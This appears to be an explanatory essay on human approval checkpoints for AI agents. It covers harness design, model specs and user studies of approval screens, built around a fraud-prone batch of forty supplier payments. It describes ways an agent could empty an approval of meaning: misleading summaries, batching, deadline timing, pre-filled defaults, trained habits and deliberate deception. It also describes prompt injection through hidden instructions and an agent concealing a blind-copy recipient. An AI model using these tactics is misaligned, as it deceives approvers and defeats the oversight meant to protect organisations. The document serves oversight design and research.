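# Should AI agents protect the meaningfulness of human approval?

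## What an approval checkpoint is and how it can lose its meaning

An approval checkpoint is a point where an AI agent must wait for a person's approval before continuing. Companies put checkpoints before actions that spend money, destroy data or reach people outside the company, assuming that the person will look at what they are approving, but often people don't. The agent can contribute to this because it usually writes the description that the person uses to judge the request. Researchers and developers disagree about the remedy. Some would make the agent responsible for keeping approval meaningful, some would rely on the design of the software and the organisation around it, and others would leave most approvals to automated checks and only a few to people.

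### From proposed action to click

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, defines an agent as a model that directs its own steps and tool use while it works on a task. The agent plans, acts, looks at the result, adjusts and repeats. When someone asks Claude to file the receipts from a business trip, for example, Claude transcribes each photo, picks out the amount and the vendor, chooses a category and submits the claim through their company's expense system. If the system flags a hotel bill for exceeding the nightly cap, Claude may stop and ask whether to look up the expense policy on the shared drive.

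The model by itself only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, runs its tool calls, displays the approval dialog and enforces permissions. United Nations University's *Engineering and Governing the Agent Harness* (2026) uses the term in much the same broad sense, for the software and settings that connect a model to its context, its tools and the outside world. Anthropic uses it more narrowly, for the instructions and guardrails only.

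When the model in Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, proposes to run a project's tests, it produces a tool call. The call names the tool (here Bash, which runs typed commands) and fills in fields that Anthropic lists as command, description and timeout. The harness checks the call against the user's permission rules, starting with those that deny, then those that ask, then those that allow, and applies the first match. If no rule or setting has let the call through, the harness pauses and shows a prompt. In Anthropic's example, the prompt shows the description "Run the test suite", the command `npm test` and four possible answers: yes; yes, and stop asking about commands of this form; yes, and switch to a mode with fewer prompts; no. After a yes, the harness runs the command and returns the output to the model. After a no, it blocks the command and sends the model any comment the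 person typed as the reason. With one keypress, the second answer creates a rule that also covers future sessions in the same project.

The model writes both the command and its description, but only the command will run. None of the steps above checks whether the description matches the command. An approver who can read shell commands can check this, but one who can't has to rely on the description.

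OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security* describes an optional log event for each approval decision in Codex, the company's programming agent. The event records whether the answer was yes or no and whether it came from a setting or a user, so a user's careful approval produces the same entry as a careless one.

### Approving an action, a plan or finished work

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, surveyed 21 agent products as of April 2026 and found that 15 of them stop during a task to ask for approval. Most ask about single actions, such as shell commands in Claude Code, terminal commands in the general-purpose agent Manus, and calls to outside services in ChatGPT Actions. The products differ in what they show the approver. By default, ChatGPT Actions and Manus show little more than a question about whether to allow the action.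 Claude Code shows the literal command, and Google's Gemini CLI adds an explanation of the risk when it asks for wider permissions. The most common design lets the approver answer yes or no, with an option to remember the yes. Each time someone picks that option, the agent can do more without asking. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, also lets the approver edit the action before it runs.

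Some products sort actions by seriousness before asking for approval. According to a companion report to the Singapore Consensus on AI safety research (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's browsing agent Operator asked for confirmation before steps with real-world consequences, required the user to keep watching on sensitive sites such as email, and refused certain high-risk tasks.

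Approving actions one at a time quickly becomes tiresome. Wang and colleagues report that one instruction to reorganise a program's login code can trigger dozens of prompts, and Anthropic acknowledges that users sometimes stop paying attention to them. Its answer was Plan Mode, in which Claude explores the project and writes a plan but doesn't change the code until the user approves the whole plan. According to Anthropic's documentation, the user can then approve the plan and let the work proceed with few further prompts, approve it but still review each edit, or send it back. So approving the plan can also mean giving up most later checkpoints. And because a plan is a forecast, it can leave out the specifics of what the user is approving. "Pay this month's approved invoices" is a sensible plan, but it gives no details of any particular invoice.

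A person can also approve a finished piece of work. Programmers have long done this with a diff, which shows the lines a change adds and removes, or a pull request, which proposes merging a change into the shared code. Devin, a programming agent from Cognition, asks for approval of its plan and later of the pull request. Claude Code has a mode that edits files freely for users who prefer to review afterwards, and OpenAI advises Codex users to treat its output like any other pull request. This works because software teams can hold a change in a separate copy until someone accepts it. A bank transfer has no separate copy, so the approver either reviews a draft, which amounts to approving an action, or reviews the transfer too late to prevent it.

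Wang and colleagues point out that the everyday prompt about a single command gives the approver the least information, while diffs and plans, which give the most, accompany the rarer kinds of approval.

Their survey found no product in which a model checks actions against what the user intended, but such products now exist. By November 2026, most new Claude Code sessions start in auto mode, in which a second model reviews actions in the user's place and blocks some of them, including those that go beyond the request. Codex offers a similar reviewer as an option. Users of these products can still write rules that force a prompt, but many people now have to opt in to approving actions themselves.

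### Who controls what the approver sees

The model writes the explanation. It also decides how to divide a task into calls, which strongly influences how many requests arrive and in what order. Its influence is greatest when the agent asks the approver a question. Anthropic tells developers that Claude then writes up to four questions, with two to four answer options each, and the application only displays them and returns the selection. An approver who wants to give a different answer can do so only if the developer has added a free-text box.

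The harness displays the approval dialog, and its makers choose which parts of the call appear, which answers are available and which key means yes. Even small choices matter. Claude Code offers to remember a yes only when the prompt can show everything that answer would allow, so the user doesn't give lasting approval to something the prompt couldn't show. But the key combination that switches modes elsewhere in the program approves the plan when pressed at the plan prompt. The harness also enforces the outcome. Written instructions may influence what Claude attempts, but they don't change what Claude Code permits.

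The organisation that deploys the agent sets the rules for approval. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Workspace Agents for Enterprise and Business* covers agents that employees build and share with colleagues. Any action that sends, edits, posts or deletes is set to "Always ask" by default, but for some apps the employee who builds the agent can change this to "Never ask" or write a custom policy. Administrators control which apps and actions are available, according to OpenAI's *Workspace agents security overview*. Bengio and colleagues recommend a similar split, in which developers build the pause mechanism and the interface, and deployers match oversight to the risk and reversibility of each action. The organisation also makes decisions outside the software's settings, such as who the approver is, how much other work that person has, and what happens to someone who says no.

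### What makes a yes meaningful

Approval is meaningful when the person giving it has the relevant facts, the competence to understand them, the time to consider them and the authority to refuse, and actually weighs the decision. The UK's data protection regulator applies similar criteria to human involvement in automated decisions. Any of these conditions can be missing without any visible sign.

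An agent that cleans up a hotel chain's servers might ask an employee for permission to delete some old booking records. The log would show a user's approval in each of the following five cases, even though the approval would not be a meaningful check. The request might omit that the records include the only copy of last year's invoices. It might include this only in a line of database code, and go to a receptionist who can't read it. An engineer who can read the code might get the request by phone two minutes before the nightly maintenance slot ends, with too little time to check it. A trainee might have the knowledge and time to check it, but be unable to refuse because the head of IT has ordered that the deletion go ahead that day. Or an engineer might have the facts, skill, time and authority to decide, but approve the request without paying attention.

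Only the last of these is clearly a perfunctory approval, or rubber stamp, given without weighing the matter. Making approvers more attentive would not help the trainee, who may already have weighed the matter with great care.

Two tendencies make perfunctory approval likely even among competent people. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated suggestion even when available evidence shows that it is wrong, and it can affect even the first request of the day. Approval fatigue is the decline in attention that comes with many similar requests. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, add a complication specific to agents: the approver is often also the user. The person who has to hold up the task to review it therefore also wants it finished.

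### Forty payments

A company's agent prepares its weekly supplier payments by collecting the invoices and looking up each supplier's bank details. This week it has assembled forty payments, which the finance manager must approve before they go to the bank. Thirty-nine go to accounts the company has paid before. The other, £18,600 to a packaging supplier, goes to an account added to the records two days ago, after someone emailed to say the supplier had changed banks. The email may be genuine, but fraudsters send emails just like it, and nobody has taken the usual precaution of ringing the supplier on a number already on file. The agent can read the date of the change in the supplier database, and the manager would stop the payment if she noticed that date.

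Batching could lead her to approve the payment without noticing it. The agent submits all forty as one request with one total and one button, and the new account is in row 27 of a table, so approving the table also approves that row. Forty separate dialogs might do no better, because by the twenty-seventh she has already approved twenty-six harmless requests that looked the same.

Framing could make the approval lose its meaning even if every word is true. The summary above the table reads "Forty payments to existing suppliers, all matched to invoices". The supplier exists and the invoice is real, but the summary doesn't mention that the account is new.

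Timing can also make an approval less meaningful. The agent finishes the list at noon on Friday but sends the request at 4:50, ten minutes before the bank's cut-off. That leaves the manager too little time to phone the supplier. The delay also makes rejecting the batch more harmful, because thirty-nine other suppliers would then wait until Monday for their money.

Pre-filled defaults are another way an approval checkpoint can lose its meaning. The approval form has a field for whether someone has verified the bank details, and the agent has entered "yes" based on the email itself. The "Approve all" button is already selected, so pressing Enter releases the money. To stop the payment, the manager has to change a default she did not choose.

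The agent may not have set all of this up. It wrote the summary and filled in the field, but the harness may have preselected the button, and the company may have decided long ago to send payments in one batch on Friday afternoons.

### Accident, habit and intent

The payment may go through because the agent left out the change of bank details by accident. The company's template for payment runs has columns only for supplier, invoice and amount, so the agent filled in those. Nothing in the agent or its training inclined it to omit the change.

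An agent can also make approval less meaningful through a learned habit. Developers commonly train models on human feedback and judge deployed agents partly by whether users approve of what they do. Mitchell and colleagues describe a possible loop in which tired overseers approve quickly, the system counts the approvals as successes, and further training pushes the agent towards confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. They have not measured this risk, but it could arise without ill will if developers want considered approval but count every approval, considered or not. OpenAI acknowledges a related pressure in Codex, where training the main agent to complete the user's task inclines it to treat an approval boundary as an obstacle. In the payments case, caveats in earlier summaries led to questions and delays while clean summaries went through, so the agent now writes clean summaries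 out of habit, without any calculation about this manager or supplier.

When the agent acts with intent, it predicts that the manager would refuse if she saw the new account, and it chooses the wording or timing of its request for that reason. Mitchell and colleagues also raise this possibility for agents that can predict what an overseer is unlikely to inspect. The agent's goal might simply be to finish the task. The goal could also come from a prompt injection attack, in which the email about the new bank account contained hidden instructions to the agent.

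The manager's screen and the log may look identical in all of these cases, but the remedy depends on the cause. An extra column in the template deals with the accident but probably not with the habit, which can reappear in other wording for as long as training rewards getting quick approval. If the agent means to get the payment through, its own assurances about the bank details are very weak evidence, and the warning has to come from something the agent does not write, such as a check that compares each account number with the one the company paid last time.

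## The case that agents owe the approver a real decision

In the payments example, the agent had access to the date the supplier's bank details changed but left it out of its summary. Many people would say it owed the finance manager that date. One view of approval checkpoints starts from this intuition. On this view, the agent is responsible for keeping approval meaningful, so it has to do more than get a click, because the approver may click without making a real decision.

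### Four premises

The argument runs as follows:

1. An approver's yes gives the agent permission, and makes the approver responsible for the result, only if the approver could judge the request and did judge it.
2. The agent makes many of the choices that settle whether this happens.
3. An agent that foresees that one of its choices will defeat the approver's judgement, and makes that choice anyway, has not obtained approval.
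4. The agent is often the only party in a position to notice that judgement is failing.

If all four are true, the agent should word, group and time its requests so that the approver really decides, and should act when it notices that she isn't deciding.

The premise about judgement has a long history in medicine. In *A History and Theory of Informed Consent* (1986), Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp distinguished consent that satisfies an institution's rules from consent in which a patient understands an intervention and freely authorises it. A signed form can satisfy a hospital's rules even if the patient understood none of it.

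The UK Supreme Court reasoned similarly in *Montgomery v Lanarkshire Health Board* (2015). Nadine Montgomery, who had diabetes, faced a 9–10% risk that her baby's shoulders would get stuck during a vaginal birth. Her obstetrician didn't tell her, partly because the obstetrician believed that women who heard about the risk would ask for a caesarean. This happened during the birth, and the baby was severely injured. The court held that doctors must take reasonable care to make patients aware of material risks. A risk is material if a reasonable person in the patient's position would probably consider it significant, or if the doctor should know that this patient would. The court added that a doctor doesn't meet this duty by overwhelming the patient with technical detail or by routinely collecting signatures.

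English contract law is stricter with people who sign without reading. In *L'Estrange v Graucob* (1934), the court held a café owner to an order for a cigarette machine that she had signed without reading the small print. It would have decided otherwise if the seller had misrepresented the terms. A similar rule seems right for approvals. A finance manager who has a clear summary, time to read it and the power to refuse, but clicks without looking, is still responsible for what she approved. So the premise is too strong, because responsibility passes to an approver who had a fair chance to judge, whether or not she took it. But her inattention removes the protection that the checkpoint should have given the company, and an agent that knows she didn't look has good reason to worry about the payment.

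The premise about the agent's choices is the easiest to defend, as the payments case shows. But the harness and the company may have made some of the choices in that case, and under this argument the agent can be accountable only for what it could have done differently.

Foresight needs a similar limit. Suppose the last invoice arrives at 4:45 and the agent sends the batch at 4:50. It can foresee that the manager will have to hurry, but it couldn't have sent the batch earlier, unlike an agent that finished at noon and waited. The premise is convincing only where the agent had a better option that was reasonably easy to take. Where it did, the premise implies that the agent shouldn't make the payment based on that approval, even though the harness would now allow it.

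The last premise is only half true, because the agent is well placed to notice something unusual in a request but often can't easily tell whether the approver has stopped reading. It has more information about the request than anyone else, since it has read the invoices, the email and the supplier database, but it may have very little about the approver. In Claude Code, for example, the output the model receives after an approval doesn't show whether the person took a minute or half a second. The harness could measure that, but it has no information about which row matters.

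### Who takes the blame for an empty yes

A checkpoint that doesn't work can leave the approver worse off than no checkpoint at all. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator often takes the blame, even if they had little control over what happened. Just as a car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash and protects the driver, the operator absorbs the blame and protects the system and the people who built it.

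One of her cases is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A relief valve had stuck open, but a light on the control panel led the operators to think it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. Much of the blame still fell on the operators.

If the £18,600 goes to a fraudster, the log will show that the finance manager approved the payment. The checkpoint lets the company ask her why she said yes, when it would otherwise have to ask why its software paid an unverified account. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the burden of overseeing agents already falls almost entirely on users, because guidelines and interface messages tell them to review and double-check while the products give them almost no means to do it.

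An agent can make this problem worse by warning about everything. If all forty payments carry a note that bank details may be out of date, the manager learns nothing about row 27, but the company now has written proof that the agent warned her. Even an honest request can't protect the trainee whose boss has ordered the deletion. The company decides who takes the blame, and the agent has little influence over that.

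### Three duties of different strength

The four premises can support three different duties.

The weakest duty is the duty not to exploit, which forbids the agent from choosing wording, grouping, timing or defaults because they weaken review. This duty applies even if others could also notice a problem. It doesn't need the full premise about foresight, because it covers only choices the agent makes for their effect on the approver. Someone who thinks agents owe approvers very little could still accept it. But it rules out very little. An agent doesn't violate it by leaving out the new account because the template has no column for it, or by writing clean summaries out of habit.

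Both of those agents have a duty to disclose, which requires them to tell the approver, before the decision, what bears on it. The duty rests on the approver's need for facts and on the agent's control over the description and better knowledge of the content. It doesn't depend on foresight, since an agent that never considered the effect of its summary has still failed to pass on the date. The materiality test from *Montgomery* transfers fairly well. A reasonable finance manager would attach significance to a bank account that is two days old, and probably none to a change in an invoice's font.

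The duty to maintain is the strongest. The agent must act to keep review real, for example by taking the new account out of the batch and presenting it alone, or by saying that review seems to have lapsed. This duty needs all four premises, but the two examples depend on them in different ways. The agent can separate out a payment if it knows something about the payment, but to say that review has lapsed it has to know something about the manager, and it often has little evidence for that. Collecting better evidence also has drawbacks. Mitchell and colleagues, who favour measuring how well approvers are reviewing, concede that this is a form of workplace surveillance, that employers could reuse the data to assess performance, and that people may start trying to score well on the measure.

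### From the developer's duty to the model's

In an August 2026 paper, Mitchell and colleagues defend real oversight but place the duty to protect it on people. They start from Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 "irony of automation", the idea that as a system does more, its operator's skills and awareness fade, leaving the operator least prepared to step in when it matters most. They argue that agents now have this effect on the people who approve their actions: "oversight degrades the overseer". They conclude that developers must build software that supports attention and judgement, and that deployers must protect approvers through training, rotation and other changes to how they work. Both should treat the needs of overseers as at least as important as the capability of the agent.

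Mitchell and colleagues answer three objections. One is that the harm to people's thinking is modest and will fade as they get used to agents, much as they learned how far to trust search engines. They reply that search engine users evaluate results, while agent users are expected to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. They add that agents are improving too quickly for people to adapt. The distinction between search engines and agents is a good reply. Their evidence of lasting harm is weaker, since it includes self-reports and an early study of brain activity in people writing essays with a language model, which differs from approving payments.

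Another objection is that better explanations and logs will solve the problem. Supporters of this view partly agree. But explanations can be wrong, they can anchor the approver on the agent's answer, and evaluating them takes the same abilities that heavy use of agents wears down. A better interface also can't fix a work schedule that exhausts people, or give an approver expertise they don't have.

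The third objection is that well-aligned models will make human oversight unnecessary. Mitchell and colleagues answer that this depends on advances nobody has demonstrated, that safety frameworks and regulations require oversight now, and that agents serving people with conflicting needs will always fail some of those people. They also doubt that training on users' preferences can align models that well, because users tend to prefer fluent, agreeable output even when it makes them less sceptical. This is a fair answer to anyone who expects flawless models, but it is weaker against the more modest proposal of an automated check that catches more than a tired person does.

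None of this gives the model itself a duty without two further premises. The first is that some of the relevant choices arise only while the agent is working. A developer can and should build a check for new bank accounts, but can't list every fact that will matter to every approver. Mitchell and colleagues partly support this premise when they argue that nobody can list in advance what a flexible agent will do. The second premise is that the model can recognise the facts that matter to an approver and adjust its request. Current models can plainly do this in a case as simple as row 27, but whether they do it reliably needs testing.

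Nobody can sue or dismiss an AI agent, so it needs explaining what a duty would mean for one. The most modest answer is that the duty is a standard of conduct that developers write down, train for and test. People remain responsible when the model falls short of it. Otherwise a company could use its model as a crumple zone to absorb the blame for a bad approval, as it now uses its finance manager.

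### What developers have written for their models

Three large developers have published standards of this kind. All three give high priority to human control but offer much less guidance on what makes a particular approval real.

Anthropic's *Claude's new constitution* summarises the document that sets out how the company wants Claude to behave. The first priority it lists is being broadly safe, which means "not undermining appropriate human mechanisms to oversee AI". The full text, *Claude's constitution* (January 2026), says Claude should not create false impressions, even through technically true statements or selective framing. Claude should also share relevant information by default, though other considerations can outweigh this, and should not influence people by exploiting psychological weaknesses. Under these rules, it would be wrong for an agent to write the summary "Forty payments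 to existing suppliers" to hide the new account.

The constitution also treats the moment before a potentially destructive action as the time when pausing for human confirmation is most likely to be worthwhile. If another AI agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that someone approved. These passages cover when to ask and whether an approval is genuine, but not how to group requests, what time of day to send them, or what to do if a genuine approver has stopped reading them.

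OpenAI revised its Model Spec, the equivalent document for its GPT models, on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models now take more consequential actions and need good judgement in situations their instructions don't cover. The revision organises the guidance around five values. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), honesty includes being truthful about the model's actions and uncertainty, and human agency means strengthening people's ability "to understand, choose and act for themselves". Both values fit the duty to disclose, but they are very general.

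The new guidance on oversight comes closer to the duty to maintain. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports that GPT must support oversight, make its actions legible and flag evidence that oversight has been compromised. Compromised oversight could include a finance manager clicking through forty payments, or it could mean only something like a disabled monitoring system. Only a model trained on the broader reading would speak up at row 27.

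In its *Model Spec* (2025), OpenAI includes among its most basic commitments promises not to allow its models to be used for manipulation or for undermining human autonomy. Mowshowitz reports that these commitments are unchanged. They appear alongside rules about mass surveillance and civic participation, which are very different concerns from the default on a payment form.

The principle that GPT should control and communicate the side effects of its actions used to bind the model whatever a user wanted. Mowshowitz notes that one of the changes made it a user-level principle, which users can explicitly override. So a user may be able to switch off the guidance that would lead the agent to mention an unwelcome consequence. OpenAI also leans towards having agents ask less. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, it expects them to fill in missing details themselves while carefully controlling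 real-world side effects.

Microsoft AI's *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* is still a draft. *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* (Revell, 2026) describes a 37-page document that aims to keep humans in meaningful control of superintelligence and should guide the company's models from 2027. THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026) adds that the code ranks human control above finishing a task, and that a model must fail a task rather than work around the rules. These rules clearly forbid an agent from skipping an approval checkpoint. It is less clear whether an agent breaks them if it requests approval as instructed, but does so at 4:50 on a Friday, when the approver may be in a hurry, with a summary that is accurate but misleading.

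Written standards are only evidence of what developers want. Anthropic acknowledges that Claude may not always live up to the constitution, and KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) quotes OpenAI's admission that its models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec".

### Is this paternalism?

An obvious objection to the duty to maintain is that it is paternalistic, since the finance manager is an adult doing her own job. If she wants to approve forty payments in four seconds, an agent that delays her because it thinks she should concentrate is putting its judgement above hers. Doctors used to justify withholding information in much the same way, by claiming to know what was good for the patient, and informed consent developed partly to protect patients from this.

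The reply is that the duties govern how the agent makes its own request, while the manager keeps the decision. Telling her that an account is two days old doesn't overrule her, but leaving out the date to get the payment through would make the decision for her. OpenAI's new wording, as Mowshowitz quotes it, makes a similar distinction. GPT can raise considerations that a user might overlook, such as later regret about an angry email, but it must not treat its prediction of what the user would decide as "a decision the user has already made".

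This reply works very well for disclosure, but less well for an agent that asks "Are you sure?" three times or refuses a clear yes because it came quickly, since that agent is interfering with the decision itself. A reasonable limit is for the agent to raise a concern once, plainly, and then act on an informed answer from someone with the authority to give it.

The complaint is also weaker when the approver is acting for someone else. Paternalism means overriding people for their own good, and the £18,600 belongs to the company. If company policy requires a phone call before anyone pays a new account, an agent that insists on the call isn't being paternalistic towards the manager. Someone approving purchases with their own money has a much stronger case for telling the agent to go ahead.

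### Four hard cases

**A user says "stop asking me".** Users can decline to review routine actions, just as patients can decline to hear about risks. The agent should generally respect that, provided the organisation lets this user waive approval. But if the manager says it after twenty-six payments to familiar accounts, she has probably agreed only to more payments like those, and the agent shouldn't treat her words as permission to pay a new account. It should tell her how it understands the waiver when she gives it: "I'll pay known accounts without asking, and check with you about new ones." She can then widen the permission. An agent that asks a stream of trivial questions to provoke the waiver breaks even the weakest duty.

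When the last invoice arrives fifteen minutes before the bank's cut-off, the agent has to mention the deadline, because it is real and bears on the decision. This puts pressure on the manager, but the pressure comes from the bank. The agent should also say what would happen if the payments missed the deadline, and look for ways to reduce the harm from rushing. It can offer to send the thirty-nine familiar payments now and hold the unfamiliar one until someone has phoned the supplier, so that only one supplier waits until Monday instead of forty.

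A manager approving payments at 11:40 at night asks a question that the summary above it already answers, and she seems tired. The agent could be wrong about that, and quick approval of routine payments may be sensible. It can put the unusual payment first, explain in one sentence why it is unusual, and suggest leaving anything that isn't urgent until the morning, all without mentioning her tiredness. If she understands the point, has the authority and still wants to go ahead, the agent's duty to maintain meaningful approval doesn't entitle it to refuse.

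**Approving in bulk makes sense.** Forty separate dialogs would waste the manager's time and probably her attention. Mitchell and colleagues recommend support for batch review, in which the agent finishes a logical unit of work and presents it as a whole, because people can judge related actions better together. So the duty to maintain doesn't necessarily favour more prompts, but it does require the agent to think about what belongs in the batch. The forty payments share a due date, but one of them should be presented separately to help the manager spot fraud.

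## The case for protecting approval through interfaces and organisations

The duties described so far all need the agent's cooperation. An agent fooled by a fraudster's email won't set row 27 apart for the finance manager, because it has no reason to think the row is unusual. Some people argue that a safeguard shouldn't depend on the good behaviour of the agent it guards against. They want software outside the agent's influence to record the agent's actions and write the approval request from that record. They also want employers to give approvers the time, knowledge and authority to act on what they read.

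### Why the agent's account is weak evidence

An agent can mislead people without intending to. *The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) describes fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory that tests how well agents such as Claude Code and Codex handle ordinary research tasks. In one task, the agent had to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a small light on and with it off. It should have calculated an average for each fly and then averaged across the flies, but it used a single fly to represent the group. That fly happened to move at close to the average speed, so the result fell within the range the team had set for a correct answer. The team discovered the shortcut only by going through the agent's steps.

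Asking the agent how it got its answer is a poor substitute for a record, according to Passi and Singh, because agents' explanations can be incomplete or wrong in ways that are hard to detect.

Outsiders can also mislead an agent. Irshad, Mughees and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Verifiable Action Card* that an agent working in a web browser reads reviews, adverts and hidden labels that an attacker may have written. Attackers can use this text to subvert the approval step, for example by getting the agent to write a misleading summary, so that the user approves something other than what they think they're approving. Human approval then gives no protection, because the attacker has influenced the evidence the user relies on.

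European rules for online payments tie the code a customer enters to the amount and payee the customer saw, so nobody can use the code for a different payment. Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, propose an equivalent test for agents, under which an approval protects an action only if a compromised agent can't produce the approval and the approval covers exactly the action the software then carries out.

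### From recorded events to an approval request

Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) designed an approval screen along these lines, called the Cumulative Consent Ledger, in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*. In their example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only summary totals. A vendor's note contains hidden instructions, and the agent copies raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv. It then asks to send report.csv to the auditor. The tool is allowed, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name looks normal. The request breaks the user's rule only because of where the file's contents came from, which an ordinary approval prompt doesn't show.

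A full log of the agent's work would show it, but few people would read one. Passi and Singh mention a run in which five cooperating agents exchanged 90 messages totalling 7,230 words to answer one question about the birthplaces of US presidents. The ledger lists only the events that matter to the decision.

First, a trusted recorder logs each tool call the agent makes, along with the call's arguments and effects. The recorder never uses the agent's own description of its actions.

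A second program tracks which data went into which file. Let L(z) be the set of sources behind a file z. When the agent writes a new file z′ from the inputs z₁ to zₖ, the tracker applies this rule:

L(z′) ⊇ L(z₁) ∪ … ∪ L(zₖ)

The new file inherits every source behind every input. The tracker can't distinguish between copying the raw rows into report.csv and only adding them up, so it keeps the rows in the file's history either way to ensure that a sensitive source can't be left out unnoticed.

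Before the agent sends anything, the software works out the combined effect of the pending action and the steps that led to it and compares this with the user's rule. It returns one of three verdicts: allowed, violation or unknown. It returns "unknown" when the record is incomplete, so that missing evidence isn't treated as a sign of safety.

The screen shows the reviewer the user's rule in its original words, the exact tool, file and recipient, and a short statement that the attachment comes from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The reviewer can open the events behind the statement, and decides whether the action breaks the rule without seeing the verdict.

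The last step is binding, meaning that an approval counts only for the action shown on the screen. If the file or the recipient changes afterwards, the approval no longer applies. But when Kodathala and colleagues examined ten toolkits for building agents, they found that the action could change after the approval in four of the eight where they could measure binding. Even strong binding can be incomplete. *Guarded Commits* (2026) notes that GitHub, where programmers review each other's code, ties an approval to the exact code change but not to the evidence the reviewer looked at.

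For the forty payments, a screen of this kind could show that the account number in row 27 came from an email, but only if the recorder covered the supplier database as well as the agent. If a clerk copied the number from the email into the database two days before the agent started work, the agent's own tool calls would contain no trace of the email.

### The ledger experiment

Hossain and colleagues recruited 80 unpaid volunteers through social media and assigned 20 to each of four approval screens. After two practice rounds, each volunteer decided on 12 requests from an agent, for a total of 960 decisions. Six of the requests were harmless and six broke the user's rule. The requests concerned email and calendars, shared documents, and purchasing, and some came at the end of workflows of up to 12 steps.

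The conventional prompt briefly described the action, and the next screen added the exact arguments of the call. The chronological log also showed the user's rule and every recorded event. The ledger contained the same facts as the log, but it linked the relevant events and stated their combined effect.

The main measure was the unsafe approval rate, the share of requests that people approved but should have refused. A screen could lower this rate just by making people refuse everything, so the study also reports the legitimate approval rate, the share of harmless requests that people approved.

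| Screen | Unsafe approval rate | Legitimate approval rate | Questions about the request answered correctly | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional prompt | 55.0% | 91.7% | 57.1% | 16.3 s |
| Prompt with exact arguments | 43.3% | 90.0% | 67.9% | 23.4 s |
| Chronological log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 76.7% | 38.6 s |
| Ledger | 24.2% | 85.8% | 81.7% | 33.2 s |

Unsafe approvals were 30.8 percentage points lower with the ledger than with the conventional prompt, and the log alone accounted for 22.5 of those points. Most of the benefit therefore came simply from giving people the facts. The conventional prompt also left out the user's rule, which a real user would probably remember at least roughly, so the study may make ordinary prompts look worse than they are.

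Whether arranging the facts helps is much less certain. People approved 29 of 120 unsafe requests with the ledger and 39 of 120 with the log. After adjusting for differences between people and scenarios, Hossain and colleagues estimate that the ledger lowered the unsafe approval rate by 7.9 percentage points compared with the log. Their 95% interval runs from a reduction of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8, so the ledger may be no better than the log, or slightly worse. They hadn't registered their analysis in advance, and describe it as exploratory.

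Approvals of legitimate requests fell much less than approvals of unsafe ones. This suggests that people weren't simply refusing more, although signal detection analysis, which separates accuracy from caution, is a better test of that. Still, if the ledger's rates carried over to the forty payments, the finance manager would refuse five or six good payments and have about a one in four chance of approving the bad one. She would also need about 22 minutes, compared with 11 for the conventional prompt, before making any phone calls. Her actual rates would probably differ, because half of the requests in the experiment were unsafe, and someone who meets one bad payment in a thousand has much less reason to stay alert.

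The ledger didn't help with violations that depended on links across several steps. People approved 7 of 30 of these requests with either screen. One short statement may not be enough to explain a long chain of events.

The volunteers also saw only correct statements, but real software will sometimes get them wrong. In a separate test without people, the monitoring software detected 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and returned "unknown" for six. It detected 69 of 80 violations that built up over several steps when it had the full event record, but only 51 when it had part of the record. Hossain and colleagues acknowledge that a confident but wrong statement could cause the automation bias that the ledger is meant to prevent. They haven't yet tested whether reviewers would notice such a statement.

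The same software can also block actions without asking anyone. Hossain and colleagues tested this with two small open models as agents, blocking both violations and unknowns. Forbidden actions fell from 52 to 6 in 120 malicious runs with one model, and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model completed four fewer harmless tasks out of 120. These results aren't directly comparable with those for people, but they give some support to automated checks where software can evaluate the user's rule.

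### When the agent lies about the action

Kodathala and colleagues studied trusted rendering, in which software beyond the agent's reach writes the approval card from the actual call. In one test, a user asks for a report to go to their boss, and the agent adds a blind copy to a stranger. The agent's description mentions only the boss, but the card lists both recipients. All fifteen language models acting as approvers approved the email when shown the agent's description and refused it when shown the card.

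Across all the attacks in this part of the study, the models caught 30% when they read the agent's descriptions and 98% when they read the cards. They refused no harmless requests when reading the descriptions, but refused 16% when reading the cards, mostly because the test emails contained placeholder text that looked suspicious.

Kodathala and colleagues used language models and simple programs with assumed error rates as approvers, rather than people. Irshad and colleagues also simulated the approvers when they tested a similar card for a browser agent, and no attack succeeded against it. These results show that the information an approver needs can reach the screen even when the agent lies, but neither study tested whether a tired manager would read it.

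### Asking approvers to think first

Mitchell and colleagues recommend that approvers record their own view before they see the agent's recommendation, so that it doesn't anchor them. This is a cognitive forcing function, a step that makes people think before they can accept a suggestion.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such steps in an online experiment with 199 participants. Participants saw pictures of meals and had to swap the ingredient with the most carbohydrates for a similar-tasting one that had fewer. A simulated AI gave advice, but a quarter of the time it was wrong about which ingredient to remove. Some participants had to decide before they saw the advice and could then change their answer, some had to wait 30 seconds for the advice, and others had to click a button to see it. The comparison groups saw the advice and an explanation immediately,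 in some cases with a note on how confident the AI was.

When the AI was wrong, people in the comparison groups followed its choice of ingredient 64% of the time, and people with a forcing step did so 48% of the time. The steps only partly solved the problem, since people who had one picked the right ingredient on 27% of these questions, compared with 8% in the comparison groups and 49% for people who had no AI. Across all questions, forcing steps made no significant difference to accuracy. The three steps also didn't differ significantly from each other, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting.

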